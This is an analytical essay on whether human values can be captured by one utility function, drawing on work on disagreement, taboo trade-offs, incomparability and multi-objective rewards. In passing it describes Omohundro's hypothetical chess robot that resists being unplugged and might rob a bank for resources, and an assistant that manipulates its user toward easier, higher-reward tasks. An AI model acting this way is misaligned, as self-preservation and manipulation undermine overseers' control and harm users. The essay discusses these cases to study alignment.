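Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, propose that AI researchers stop relying on the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. They call this idea the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They argue that researchers can likewise drop the axiom of convergence and build a theory of AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent.

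Leibo and colleagues cite research on disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. People who all value fairness may want equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or privileges for those of higher rank. Preventing human extinction is a widely shared goal, but people disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable to achieve it and which parts of human life must survive.

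They think that societies hold together through conventions and institutions, such as traffic laws, property rights, courts and parliaments. A woman who loses a lawsuit may think the ruling wrong and still obey it because she accepts the court's authority. Leibo and colleagues would therefore replace the question of how to align AI with human values by the question of how we can live together. They recommend four principles:

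- AI systems should have detailed information about the setting in which they are working.
- Communities should be able to adapt the systems to their own norms, within limits set by the wider society.
- The systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
- Several overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control over how the systems behave.

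The research on persistent disagreement is good evidence that ordinary education and debate do not make people agree. It is weaker evidence about ideal reflection, since the people studied had neither all the facts nor unlimited time. Real people will always have these limits, so engineers need a plan for disagreement whether or not ideal reflection would eventually end it.

Leibo and colleagues are less fair to CEV, which they cite as an example of thinking that rests on the axiom. They are right that Yudkowsky puts people's idealised wishes ahead of the ones they express. But he accepts that those wishes may never cohere, and wants the AI to stop if they do not.

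They also take their scepticism further than they need to. Because standards of evidence differ between cultures, they will not assume that people would come to agree even on questions of fact. Yet they later distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. That distinction is hard to draw without expecting some factual disputes to end in agreement.

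Letting each community set its own norms would not settle disputes between communities. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. If the baker and the couple each had an AI adapted to their own community, the two systems might give opposite advice, and a court or legislature would still have to decide. People within a community also disagree. In the surveys by Schwartz and others, most of the variation in values was between people in the same country, so a system that followed a community's norms could still go against many members' values.

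## Whether one person's values fit a single utility function

Even a machine that served only one person would need some way to represent everything that person cares about. Most designers use a utility function or something close to it. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved under what conditions a single function can represent a person's preferences exactly.

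### The four axioms

The theorem concerns gambles, which lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated these probabilities as objective chances, like those of a fair die. Abram Demski, who writes on AI alignment, lists the four axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy:

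- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds at other odds.

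If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Only the function's zero point and the size of its unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

Continuity allows preferences to be given numerical scores. Suppose a researcher sets the scores for the woman who thought of visiting her father at 10 for seeing him and 0 for a day stuck at the station. The researcher could then ask how likely the trains would have to be to run for her to have no preference between setting out and staying in. If she answered 60%, a quiet day at home would have to score 6.

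A person can hold several kinds of value and still rank every gamble consistently, so value pluralism alone does not rule out a single utility function. Problems arise when people refuse to trade one value for another at any odds, or cannot rank their options.

### A taboo with no finite weight

Suppose a devout man who never eats pork prefers a box of sweets to nothing, and nothing to eating pork. Continuity requires that, at some odds, he be indifferent between nothing and a gamble that usually gives him the sweets but occasionally makes him eat pork.

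Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, the sweets 1 and the pork −*L*. If the chance of pork is *q*, the gamble has an expected utility of (1 − *q*) − *qL*, which is positive whenever *L* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q*. So he should accept a one-in-a-million risk unless *L* is at least 999,999, and a one-in-a-billion risk unless *L* is at least 999,999,999. If he refuses however small the risk, *L* would have to be larger than every number, so no utility function can represent his preferences.

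A man who refused a 1% risk however many sweets he was offered could still have a utility function, as long as the total value of sweets to him never passed some limit. He breaks continuity only if he refuses at every level of risk, however small.

Few people seem to behave like this. The devout man may have dinner with a friend who could conceivably have mixed up the pans, and parents who call a child's life priceless still drive the child to the beach. This suggests that the taboo on pork has a very large but finite weight. But the man could answer that the taboo is against knowingly eating pork, so a mistake would not break it. His dinner with the friend would then be no evidence that he would accept a small chance of breaking the taboo.

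One repair is to give every option two scores and compare the second only when the first is tied. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions such a "lexicographic" ordering as one way for an AI system to handle values that matter infinitely more than others. This ordering violates the continuity axiom and satisfies the other three. But almost every act, even walking to the shop, changes the chance of eating pork by a tiny amount, so the first score would rarely be tied and the sweets would hardly ever affect the choice.

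Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention constraints, where a system keeps one value within limits and maximises the rest. The man might accept a risk of up to one in a million per meal and otherwise eat what he likes. But a thousand meals at that limit carry a combined risk of about one in a thousand, which he might have refused if offered all the meals at once.

### Taboo trade-offs in experiments

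The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people react to proposals for this kind of trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. The paper calls exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off.

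For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected 90 with consistent ideologies: libertarians, conservatives, liberals and Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine that American law forbade, such as votes, body parts and adoption rights for orphans. On a scale from 1 to 7, moral outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians were barely annoyed by either kind, while socialists objected even to some of the routine ones. So people also disagree about where the line falls between sacred and ordinary values.

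Just thinking about the taboo trades also seemed to affect people. Tetlock and colleagues asked the students to volunteer for a campaign against a law that would allow the sale of adoption rights. Liberals' willingness averaged 4.35 when the request came before the list of trades and 5.68 when it came after. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. They interpret this as moral cleansing, an effort to reaffirm a value after thinking about selling it, but accept that the list may simply have made the threat seem more real.

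In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. Tetlock and colleagues call this second choice a tragic trade-off, because a sacred value is at stake on both sides. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, and others that he thought about it for a long time.

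When Robert had to choose between two boys, participants were less outraged if he thought for a long time (an average of 3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). When he had to choose between Johnny and money for the hospital, the pattern reversed, with averages of 4.48 after long thought and 3.23 after a quick decision. Participants were least outraged (1.51) when he quickly chose Johnny and most outraged (5.71) when he chose the hospital after long thought.

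The participants were therefore judging how Robert decided as well as what he decided. Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that comparing some things already damages one of them. A man who works out how much money would make him give up a friend becomes a worse friend by doing so, even if he turns the money down. A utility function that scores only outcomes such as "Johnny lives" cannot represent this. A designer could have it score longer descriptions, such as "Johnny lives and Robert never hesitated", but would first have to know that hesitation matters. A system that scored all its options before acting would also weigh Johnny against the money every time, even if it always saved him.

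The experiments measured what people thought of a trade, which is weaker evidence of what they would do themselves. Tetlock and colleagues warn in a footnote that people who say a value has infinite weight may not choose as if it did. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, adds that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert could have pointed out that new equipment would save other children.

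So a machine that learned from people's statements would learn absolute prohibitions. If it learned from their behaviour instead, it would learn how much of one thing they will give up for another. These trade-offs would probably predict their behaviour better, but a machine that stated them would offend the people it had learned them from.

### Options that people cannot rank

People may refuse to choose for reasons unrelated to taboos. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, used 22 scenarios to separate taboo choices from ones that are merely difficult or confusing. Some difficult choices are a problem for a different axiom, completeness.

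The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better to her. If she were indifferent between them, any small improvement to one should make her prefer it, so an extra £500 a year should lead her to choose law. But she may well still have no preference. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. If she has no preference even with the extra £500, no assignment of utilities fits her preferences. The two careers can't have different utilities, because she prefers neither, and they can't have equal utilities, because law with the extra £500 would then have a higher utility than music and she would prefer it.

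The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several ways to resist this conclusion. One is that law or music may be better for her, but she cannot tell which because she does not know how either life would turn out. In that case a single utility function could still be correct, though nobody knows what it is.

John Broome and others think such cases result from vagueness. "At least as good as" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, that more information would not settle. On this view, either one career is better than the other or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Several utility functions would then be candidates, with no fact about which is hers.

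Chang herself thinks the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. Yet Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. We can imagine a line of sculptors running from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the one before. It would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo should be comparable too. If Chang is right, a single utility function would misrepresent the person even if that person knew everything.

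In two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete.

Defenders of completeness reply that gaps in a person's preferences make her easy to exploit. Suppose she has the better-paid law job. She has no preference between it and the clarinet, so she might swap. She also has no preference between the clarinet and the ordinary law job, so she might swap again and end up with a job she likes less than the one she started with. Following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap, because she remembers giving up the better-paid job.

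This rule protects her without giving her a utility function, but it makes her choices depend on her past. She could not accept the ordinary job, but a clarinettist who had never had the better-paid one could.

### Miller's six differences between kinds of value

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that alignment research flattens the different kinds of value within a person. In standard utility theory, he complained, there is no fundamental difference between liking one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against pork. He imagined a working mother telling a household AI that she likes chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, her baby's safety and Mass on Sundays. An AI could give each item a weight. Miller thinks it would serve her better if it also knew that these were a food preference, a fashion preference, a parental concern and a religious value, because the kinds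 differ in at least six ways:

- People bargain freely over films and hotels but treat wedding vows and religious commandments as binding.
- Some values predict others. Someone who is an Orthodox Jew probably avoids certain foods, but may like any sort of film.
- People have little reason to lie about wanting an aisle seat, and more reason to exaggerate their political or religious virtue.
- Some kinds are more heritable than others, so a sister's values are better evidence about some of a person's values than about the rest.
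- Parents and peers pass on recipes, fashions and rituals in different ways, which affects how widely they spread and how long they last.
- A child's disgust at certain foods may be permanent by the age of ten, while religious belief may waver in adolescence and settle after marriage.

Miller's list is a better argument against a crude method of learning values than against utility theory. Only the difference in whether values can be bargained over bears directly on whether a utility function can fit a person, because it includes sacred values, which violate continuity. The other differences mostly help a machine learn or predict what someone values. A machine could use all of them and still store the result as one function, though it would have to revise that function as the person aged.

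Miller also considered an objection to his own argument. Values affect what people do and say, so he suspected that a very powerful system trained on every book, film, sermon, purchase and vote on record could in principle extract every kind of value from the data, without help from psychologists. He answered that people would struggle to know whether it had succeeded. They would have to test it on each kind of value separately, because a system that understood someone's taste in food might still misunderstand her religion.

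Researchers can now use language models to test a modest version of this idea. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews several results. In one, Khamassi and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could recognise a value such as human dignity when pattern matching was enough, but failed in ambiguous situations where they had to work out causes and intentions. Those models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what 2026 models can do.

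Rozen and colleagues (2024) found that language models expressed coherent values, in line with established psychological theories, only when given a description of a person to play. Li takes this as a sign that the models have no consistent values of their own. But Miller's imagined system needs only information about how human values fit together, and a model that can play a person coherently has apparently learned some of that from text.

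The most recent result Li discusses supports Miller's answer more than his counter-case. Khan and colleagues (2025) found that surveys of models' cultural values are unreliable, because a model's apparent agreement with a culture sometimes resulted from the design of the test. Such a survey therefore could not show whether a model had extracted all the kinds of human value.

### Four theses about preferences

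Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to much more than the shape of the utility function. They call the standard approach to alignment "preferentist" and divide it into four logically separate theses that researchers often hold together. The review of 94 papers found that researchers commonly use preferences as a stand-in for values.

| Thesis | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences | People construct preferences from values and reasons, which the function leaves out, and some preferences have gaps | Model each value separately, and how people weigh them |
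| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality does not require complete preferences, and the theory does not say which preferences are acceptable | Build systems that are coherent within a task and can reason about norms |
| Aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences change, depend on context and on other people, and can be harmful | Follow the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant |
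| Aligning AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | One person's utility is hard to compare with another's, and a majority may overlook serious harm to a few | Follow standards that the people affected could agree on |

They propose replacing the utility function with a description of a decision in three stages. Someone deciding whether to emigrate might first judge each country by several values, such as political freedom and protection from poverty. She then tries to weigh these judgments against each other, which may produce a complete ranking, a partial one or none. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has. A utility function can represent that ranking only if the ranking is complete.

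The model is also meant to explain why preferences alone are a poor guide to new situations. A machine cannot predict whether an editor would like a research paper if its only information is that she preferred one earlier paper to another. Its prediction would be better if it also had the information that she valued novelty, but to judge whether the new paper was novel, it would need a record of what other researchers had already published.

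Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a system that uses one score across a person's whole life, but they accept single scores for some narrower decisions. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a score can represent the result well enough.

Their own proposal is broadly contractualist, meaning that an AI system should follow standards that the people affected could reasonably accept. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. A system that maximised the users' enjoyment would write those stories. Under a contractualist standard, the copyright holders could reasonably object and might get a veto.

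Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so the reward model learns a standard for assistants rather than what the annotators want for themselves. This is a fair description of what annotators do, but much of the original difficulty remains. People who agree that an assistant should be honest and kind may still disagree about what it should tell a man who asks whether his novel is any good. Someone still has to weigh the two values, because the final model has to give one answer.

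### Three formal repairs

The simplest way for engineers to put more than one value into a system is to score each value separately and take a weighted sum of the scores. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) represents the reward as a list of numbers, then combines them into a single number to maximise, using a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1.

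Suppose law scores 8 for income and 3 for artistry, and music scores 3 and 8. With equal weights, both careers get 5.5. If a small pay rise raises law's income score to 8.5, law gets 5.75 and ranks higher. The weighted sum therefore turns Raz's case into an ordinary tie, which any small improvement can break.

Weighted sums also fail to reward balance. A job in music law that scored 5 for both would lose under any weights, because one of the other two careers always gets at least 5.5. Multiplying the scores gives 24 for law, 24 for music and 25 for music law, so the balanced job wins. A better formula can fix this problem, but the pay rise would still break the tie between law and music.

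In 2021 David Silver and three colleagues argued in "Reward is enough" that a single reward can represent combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. A reply published the same year, "Scalar reward is not enough", disputed the view that methods based on one number are more general.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons to agree with the reply. First, an ordinary reward depends only on the current situation and action, so it has trouble representing the wish to keep a promise made last week. Engineers can solve this by including the promise in the description of the situation. Second, a single number cannot represent a gap in someone's preferences, and adding to the description does not solve this. Silver and colleagues were mainly asking what is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, and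 a reward could be enough for that without representing what a person values.

A set of utility functions handles gaps in a person's preferences better than a single function does. For example, the system keeps every weight for income from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of choosing one, and it counts one career as better than another only if that career scores higher under every weight.

| Career | Income | Artistry | Score if income counts for 0.4 | Score if income counts for 0.6 |
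|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Law with a small pay rise | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Music | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Law with the pay rise beats law without it under every weight, but how either version ranks against music depends on the weight. This is the pattern in Raz's example. Once law's income score passes 10.5, however, law beats music under every weight.

A set of utility functions does not help with sacred values, because every function in it satisfies continuity. To represent both the devout man's taboo and his uncertainty about careers, a designer would have to combine a set of functions with a lexicographic ordering or a constraint. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that richer representations have limits too. A utility function is appealing partly because it is compact and can guide choices that nobody has faced before.

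### Whether the weights come back

Multi-objective learning keeps the scores separate and searches for the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the example, music, music law and the better-paid law job are on the frontier, but the ordinary law job is not.

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap*, first posted in December 2025, that this only postpones the problem. He accepts that a frontier can represent several incomparable values, but a system must pick one option from it in order to act. He sees only three ways to do this. The system can use hidden weights, which brings back the single scale. It can choose arbitrarily, but then it is no longer acting on human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. He thinks a further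 rule for settling conflicts between values would not help, because people disagree about such rules too.

Work by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supports a good reply to Spizzirri, though none of it was written as one. Rabinowicz holds that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. If law and music are on a par for someone, a machine that picks music for her does not act against her values, but it would if it picked the ordinary law job when the better-paid one was available. Spizzirri may therefore be right that there are no correct weights, but many choices would still be wrong.

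A single choice also doesn't commit the machine to permanent weights. An observer could describe the choice of music as giving artistry more than half the weight. But a machine that really had that weight would choose music again tomorrow and would have a reason to steer the person toward it, whereas a machine with a gap could choose either option and would have no reason to steer her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show why this matters with the example of an assistant that uses different weights for different tasks but adds up its reward over all of them. This assistant gets more reward by keeping its user on high-reward tasks, so it might persuade her to give it easier instructions. It would lack this incentive if it had complete preferences within each task but no preferences between sequences of tasks. They add that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

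The assistant can handle most shopping and travel without consulting her, because she has already decided how to weigh the considerations and it can use those weights. For a hard choice, such as a career, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant explain the options and leave the decision to her.

The reply works best for an assistant with one user who has time to answer. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Such a system may face thousands of hard cases an hour, and no single person's decision would settle them. If it broke every tie in favour of safety, its choices would follow a fixed priority even if each one was permissible. If it chose at random, two people who posted the same joke might be treated differently, and the person whose post was removed would want an explanation.

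## How the contrast with a goal-maximising machine shapes models of human motivation

Hardly anyone always satisfies the conditions for a single utility function, but writers on AI have often compared people with an imagined machine that does. They wanted to stop readers from expecting an AI to think like a person. The comparison has also affected how they describe people, sometimes as too much like the machine and sometimes as its exact opposite.

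### From economic man to the paperclip maximiser

Economists had long used a similar figure. According to Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, economic theory assumed for a century that people would always choose rationally, and economists called this imaginary person *homo economicus*, or economic man. In Overcoming Bias' *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Robin Hanson writes that economists also assume by default that people are identical, know everything and have selfish, stable desires. He compares this to physicists ignoring friction, and says that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

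Computer scientists then tried to build the agent that economists had assumed. David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote in 2015 that AI researchers aim to construct "a synthetic homo economicus" (quoted in Naudé, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*).

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Steve Omohundro warned that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. He explained why in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without getting anywhere better, and other people could profit from the inconsistency. Competitors and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is already exploiting, but Omohundro expected that a machine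 able to inspect its own design would look for every possible inconsistency, until it behaved like economic man.

This overstates what consistency requires, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid exploitation, as in the choice between law and music. But an agent with circular preferences still has good reason to change them.

Omohundro's main example, discussed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It would stop anyone from unplugging it, because it cannot win games while it is off. It would refuse to learn checkers, because that would mean playing less chess. It would also seek money for chess books and tutors, and might rob a bank to get it, since nothing in its utility function counts against theft or murder. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro calls such tendencies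 "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its ultimate goal might be. An AI's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximise the number of paperclips. He thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, not because they have a drive to file them, and a paperclip maximiser would protect itself for the same sort of reason.

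### What the comparison teaches

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use an imaginary maximiser to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They call it a "machine superoptimizer" instead of a superintelligence because people associate intelligence with good traits such as honesty. As an example of the mistake of expecting such traits in machines, they mention the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may be more moral than people and cited the finding that criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this pattern may result from human brains and societies, so it is weak evidence about machines.

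"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" asks the reader to imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. The genie is immensely powerful and takes every instruction literally. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience. Told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that would be easier than satisfying their present desires, which often conflict within one person and between people.

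Comparing people with a goal-maximising machine is a good way to find values that a stated goal omits. A nurse whose manager tells her to keep the patients happy will not secretly drug them, because she also cares about their health, their consent and her job, which the manager doesn't need to mention. A machine that had only the stated goal would have no reason not to drug them. Readers who thought they cared only about pleasure, but who recoil from the universe of tiny minds, learn that they probably care about something else too. The comparison is therefore useful evidence that a single person holds varied values.

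The genie test is less useful for comparing one person with another. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from "our" negative reaction that pleasure is not the only thing "we" value. But Carlsmith's friends, who would be happy with endless repeated bliss, might tell the genie to go ahead. The test can show what a reader leaves out of a moral theory, but someone would have to run it on many readers to find out whether they all leave out the same things.

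### People as hidden maximisers

Muehlhauser and Helm also use the machine as a model for people, suggesting that "each human being contains something like a 'hidden' utility function". They note that people make inconsistent choices, for example by changing their minds when someone describes the same options differently. This could happen because the brain has several competing systems for valuing actions. Perhaps only the system that plans ahead gives valuations that a person would endorse on reflection. Researchers might then read a consistent utility function from that system and treat the other systems as interference.

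They offer this clever idea as a possibility, but they look for a utility function in people because a superoptimiser requires one. If people have no such function, their inconsistencies are not deviations from anything, and the researchers would be inventing a goal for them.

Muehlhauser and Helm also write that "humans possess a complex set of values", as if the whole species shared one set. Even if each person had a hidden function, that would not justify the phrase, because everyone's function could be different. The singular "set" makes this problem easy for readers to overlook, although Muehlhauser and Helm do later ask whose values an AI should extrapolate and how far those values would converge.

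In their own footnote, they quote a warning against this way of thinking from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous." Minsky thought people were mistaken about this because they like to believe they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it.

Carlsmith finds that people discussing Yudkowsky's arguments similarly model humans on the machine. The AI wants to fill the galaxies with paperclips and humans want to fill them with "Fun", Yudkowsky's word for a good future, so the conflict looks like a battle between two utility functions. Yudkowsky does not think human values are utilitarian, but Carlsmith points out that both sides in this picture judge the universe by how much of the right stuff it contains, as utilitarians do. The picture omits promises, property and respect for what other people want.

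### People as the machine's opposite

Other descriptions exaggerate the difference. After introducing the chess robot in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), Omohundro writes that humans are "compassionate and altruistic and balance narrow goals like playing chess with broader humanitarian goals". In this description, only the machine is single-minded, and people appear much alike.

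Omohundro adds that society monitors and punishes antisocial behaviour, so even sociopaths usually follow its norms. According to his 2013 article, sociopaths are an estimated 4% of the population, 20% of prisoners and more than half of people convicted of serious crimes. The 4% may be too high, since estimates for psychopathy, a related but narrower diagnosis, are often nearer 1%. Whatever the exact share, Omohundro assumes that some humans resemble the machine when he compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

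The exception for sociopaths is still too small. By Omohundro's own figures, close to half of the people convicted of serious crimes could be people who aren't sociopaths. The figures also don't cover most of the harm that people do in groups. A man who plants a bomb for his nation may love his children, enjoy football and feel deep sympathy for his own side's dead. He has many values and may balance them quite well on most days, but his sympathy is part of what makes him dangerous to the other side.

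Single-minded people are not always cruel. Someone may give up marriage, money and sleep to finish a cathedral or cure a disease. Whether others admire this usually depends on the goal, as it does with the machine.

Carlsmith is more careful than Omohundro about human kindness. He says that people are nicer than the paperclip maximiser, then adds, "Or: we should be." He also claims that humans often have ethical reasons to respect other people's boundaries, but limits this to liberals, as they currently see themselves.

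People can also cooperate without being kind, so a working society is limited evidence of kindness. Yudkowsky once argued that if humans were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or need vastly more policing. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that such creatures might need somewhat more policing but not vastly more. Neither measured how much cooperation depends on goodwill. But people spend a lot on locks, contracts and courts, which suggests that they can't rely on one another's compassion.

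### Near neighbours in the space of minds

A picture of the space of possible minds also supports the idea that humans are all alike. Yudkowsky describes humanity as a "tiny human dot" in that space. Bostrom calls human minds "a small and fairly tight cluster" and illustrates this with Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the British comedian. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains had the same types of neuron in the same layers, and an observer might be unable to tell which brain was whose.

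Bostrom rightly uses the example to warn against expecting an AI to have human motives, but it does not show that humans have compatible values. Arendt's brain would also have looked much like Adolf Eichmann's, yet he organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, while she fled Nazi Germany in 1933 and later reported on his trial.

The inference confuses relative distance with absolute distance. Suppose two people's values are 1 unit apart and a paperclip maximiser is a million units from both. The two people are close by comparison, but whether they can live together depends on what a difference of 1 unit involves, not on how far they are from the machine. If researchers discovered even stranger possible minds, human values would look closer together by comparison, but human disagreements would be no easier to settle.

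Bostrom's example maps the similarity of brains, but identical machinery can serve competing goals, as it does in the something maximisers. He concedes in a footnote that seemingly small differences between brains can have profound effects.

Having similar values can even cause conflict, as when newcomers want the same sea views as the people already there. An AI could still be far more dangerous than any human enemy, because it might not share even the goal of keeping people alive, but that danger does not mean humans will cooperate with one another.

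### What research on motivation suggests

If everyone had a hidden utility function, different ways of asking people what they prefer should produce the same ranking, apart from random slips. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average winnings are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

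This pattern is too regular to be random error. A common explanation is that people choosing pay most attention to the chance of winning, while people naming a price start from the size of the prize. On this view, people construct a preference when asked for one, and the question affects what they construct.

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, in which men looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Few noticed the swap, and some praised the smile of the woman in the photograph, although the woman they had chosen was not smiling. This shows that people's explanations are unreliable, but the faces belonged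 to strangers and nothing depended on the choice. Participants would presumably be more likely to notice a swap if the photograph were of someone they knew well.

Neuroscientists have found some support for the idea that brains score options. Muehlhauser and Helm report that certain neurons in primates fire at rates that reflect how much the animal expects to value each available action. They also report that these values shift with a reference point, such as what the animal is looking at or whether a person already owns the item. Scoring options at the moment of choice therefore falls far short of having a fixed function that covers every outcome in a life.

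Researchers commonly distinguish three systems that influence such valuations:

- The Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food cup moved away from them twice as fast as they approached, and came toward them if they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the food and mostly failed to learn to walk away.
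- The habitual system repeats actions that reward has followed in the past. In experiments from the early 1980s, rats that had pressed a lever for food a great many times went on pressing after the experimenters had made that food repulsive to them.
- The goal-directed system predicts the results of an action and values them. Rats with less training pressed the lever less once they had learned to dislike the food.

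Experimenters have had trouble producing the same switch to habit in people with extra training, so the result from rats may not hold for humans. Still, most people have at some point driven toward work out of habit on a day off.

Muehlhauser and Helm place the hidden utility function in the goal-directed system, which is difficult to separate from the other valuation systems. In a 2011 study they cite, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues had people play a game that distinguishes habitual from goal-directed learning. Signals in the striatum, a brain region, mixed both kinds of valuation in proportions that matched each player's choices. So there may be no purely goal-directed signal for researchers to measure.

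People also probably would not always endorse the system that plans, since that system may work perfectly in a swindler. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew that nobody would get hurt, but their bodies showed more signs of stress than when they watched someone else do it. They were reacting to the act itself, since there was no bad outcome to predict. Many people would be glad to have this reaction, even though Muehlhauser and Helm might call it blind, and would not want to lose it in order to plan more consistently.

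In many choices, people also stop looking before they have found the best option. Muehlhauser and Helm report that the brain sometimes selects the action with the highest expected value and sometimes takes the first one that passes a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon called the second method satisficing. A woman looking for a flat may take the first one that is dry, affordable and near her work. An economist could still describe her as maximising by counting the time, effort and money that further searching would take. People differ in how much they search. In a 2006 study of graduating students by Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz, those who habitually looked for the best option got starting salaries about 20% higher than the others but were less satisfied with their jobs.

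Satiation is another difference between people and the paperclip maximiser. Someone who has just eaten a plate of sausages has less desire for another, though she may still want cake. But a utility function can represent this, as the square roots did for music and gardens, so satiation shows only that a machine that pursues one thing without limit is an unusual kind of maximiser.

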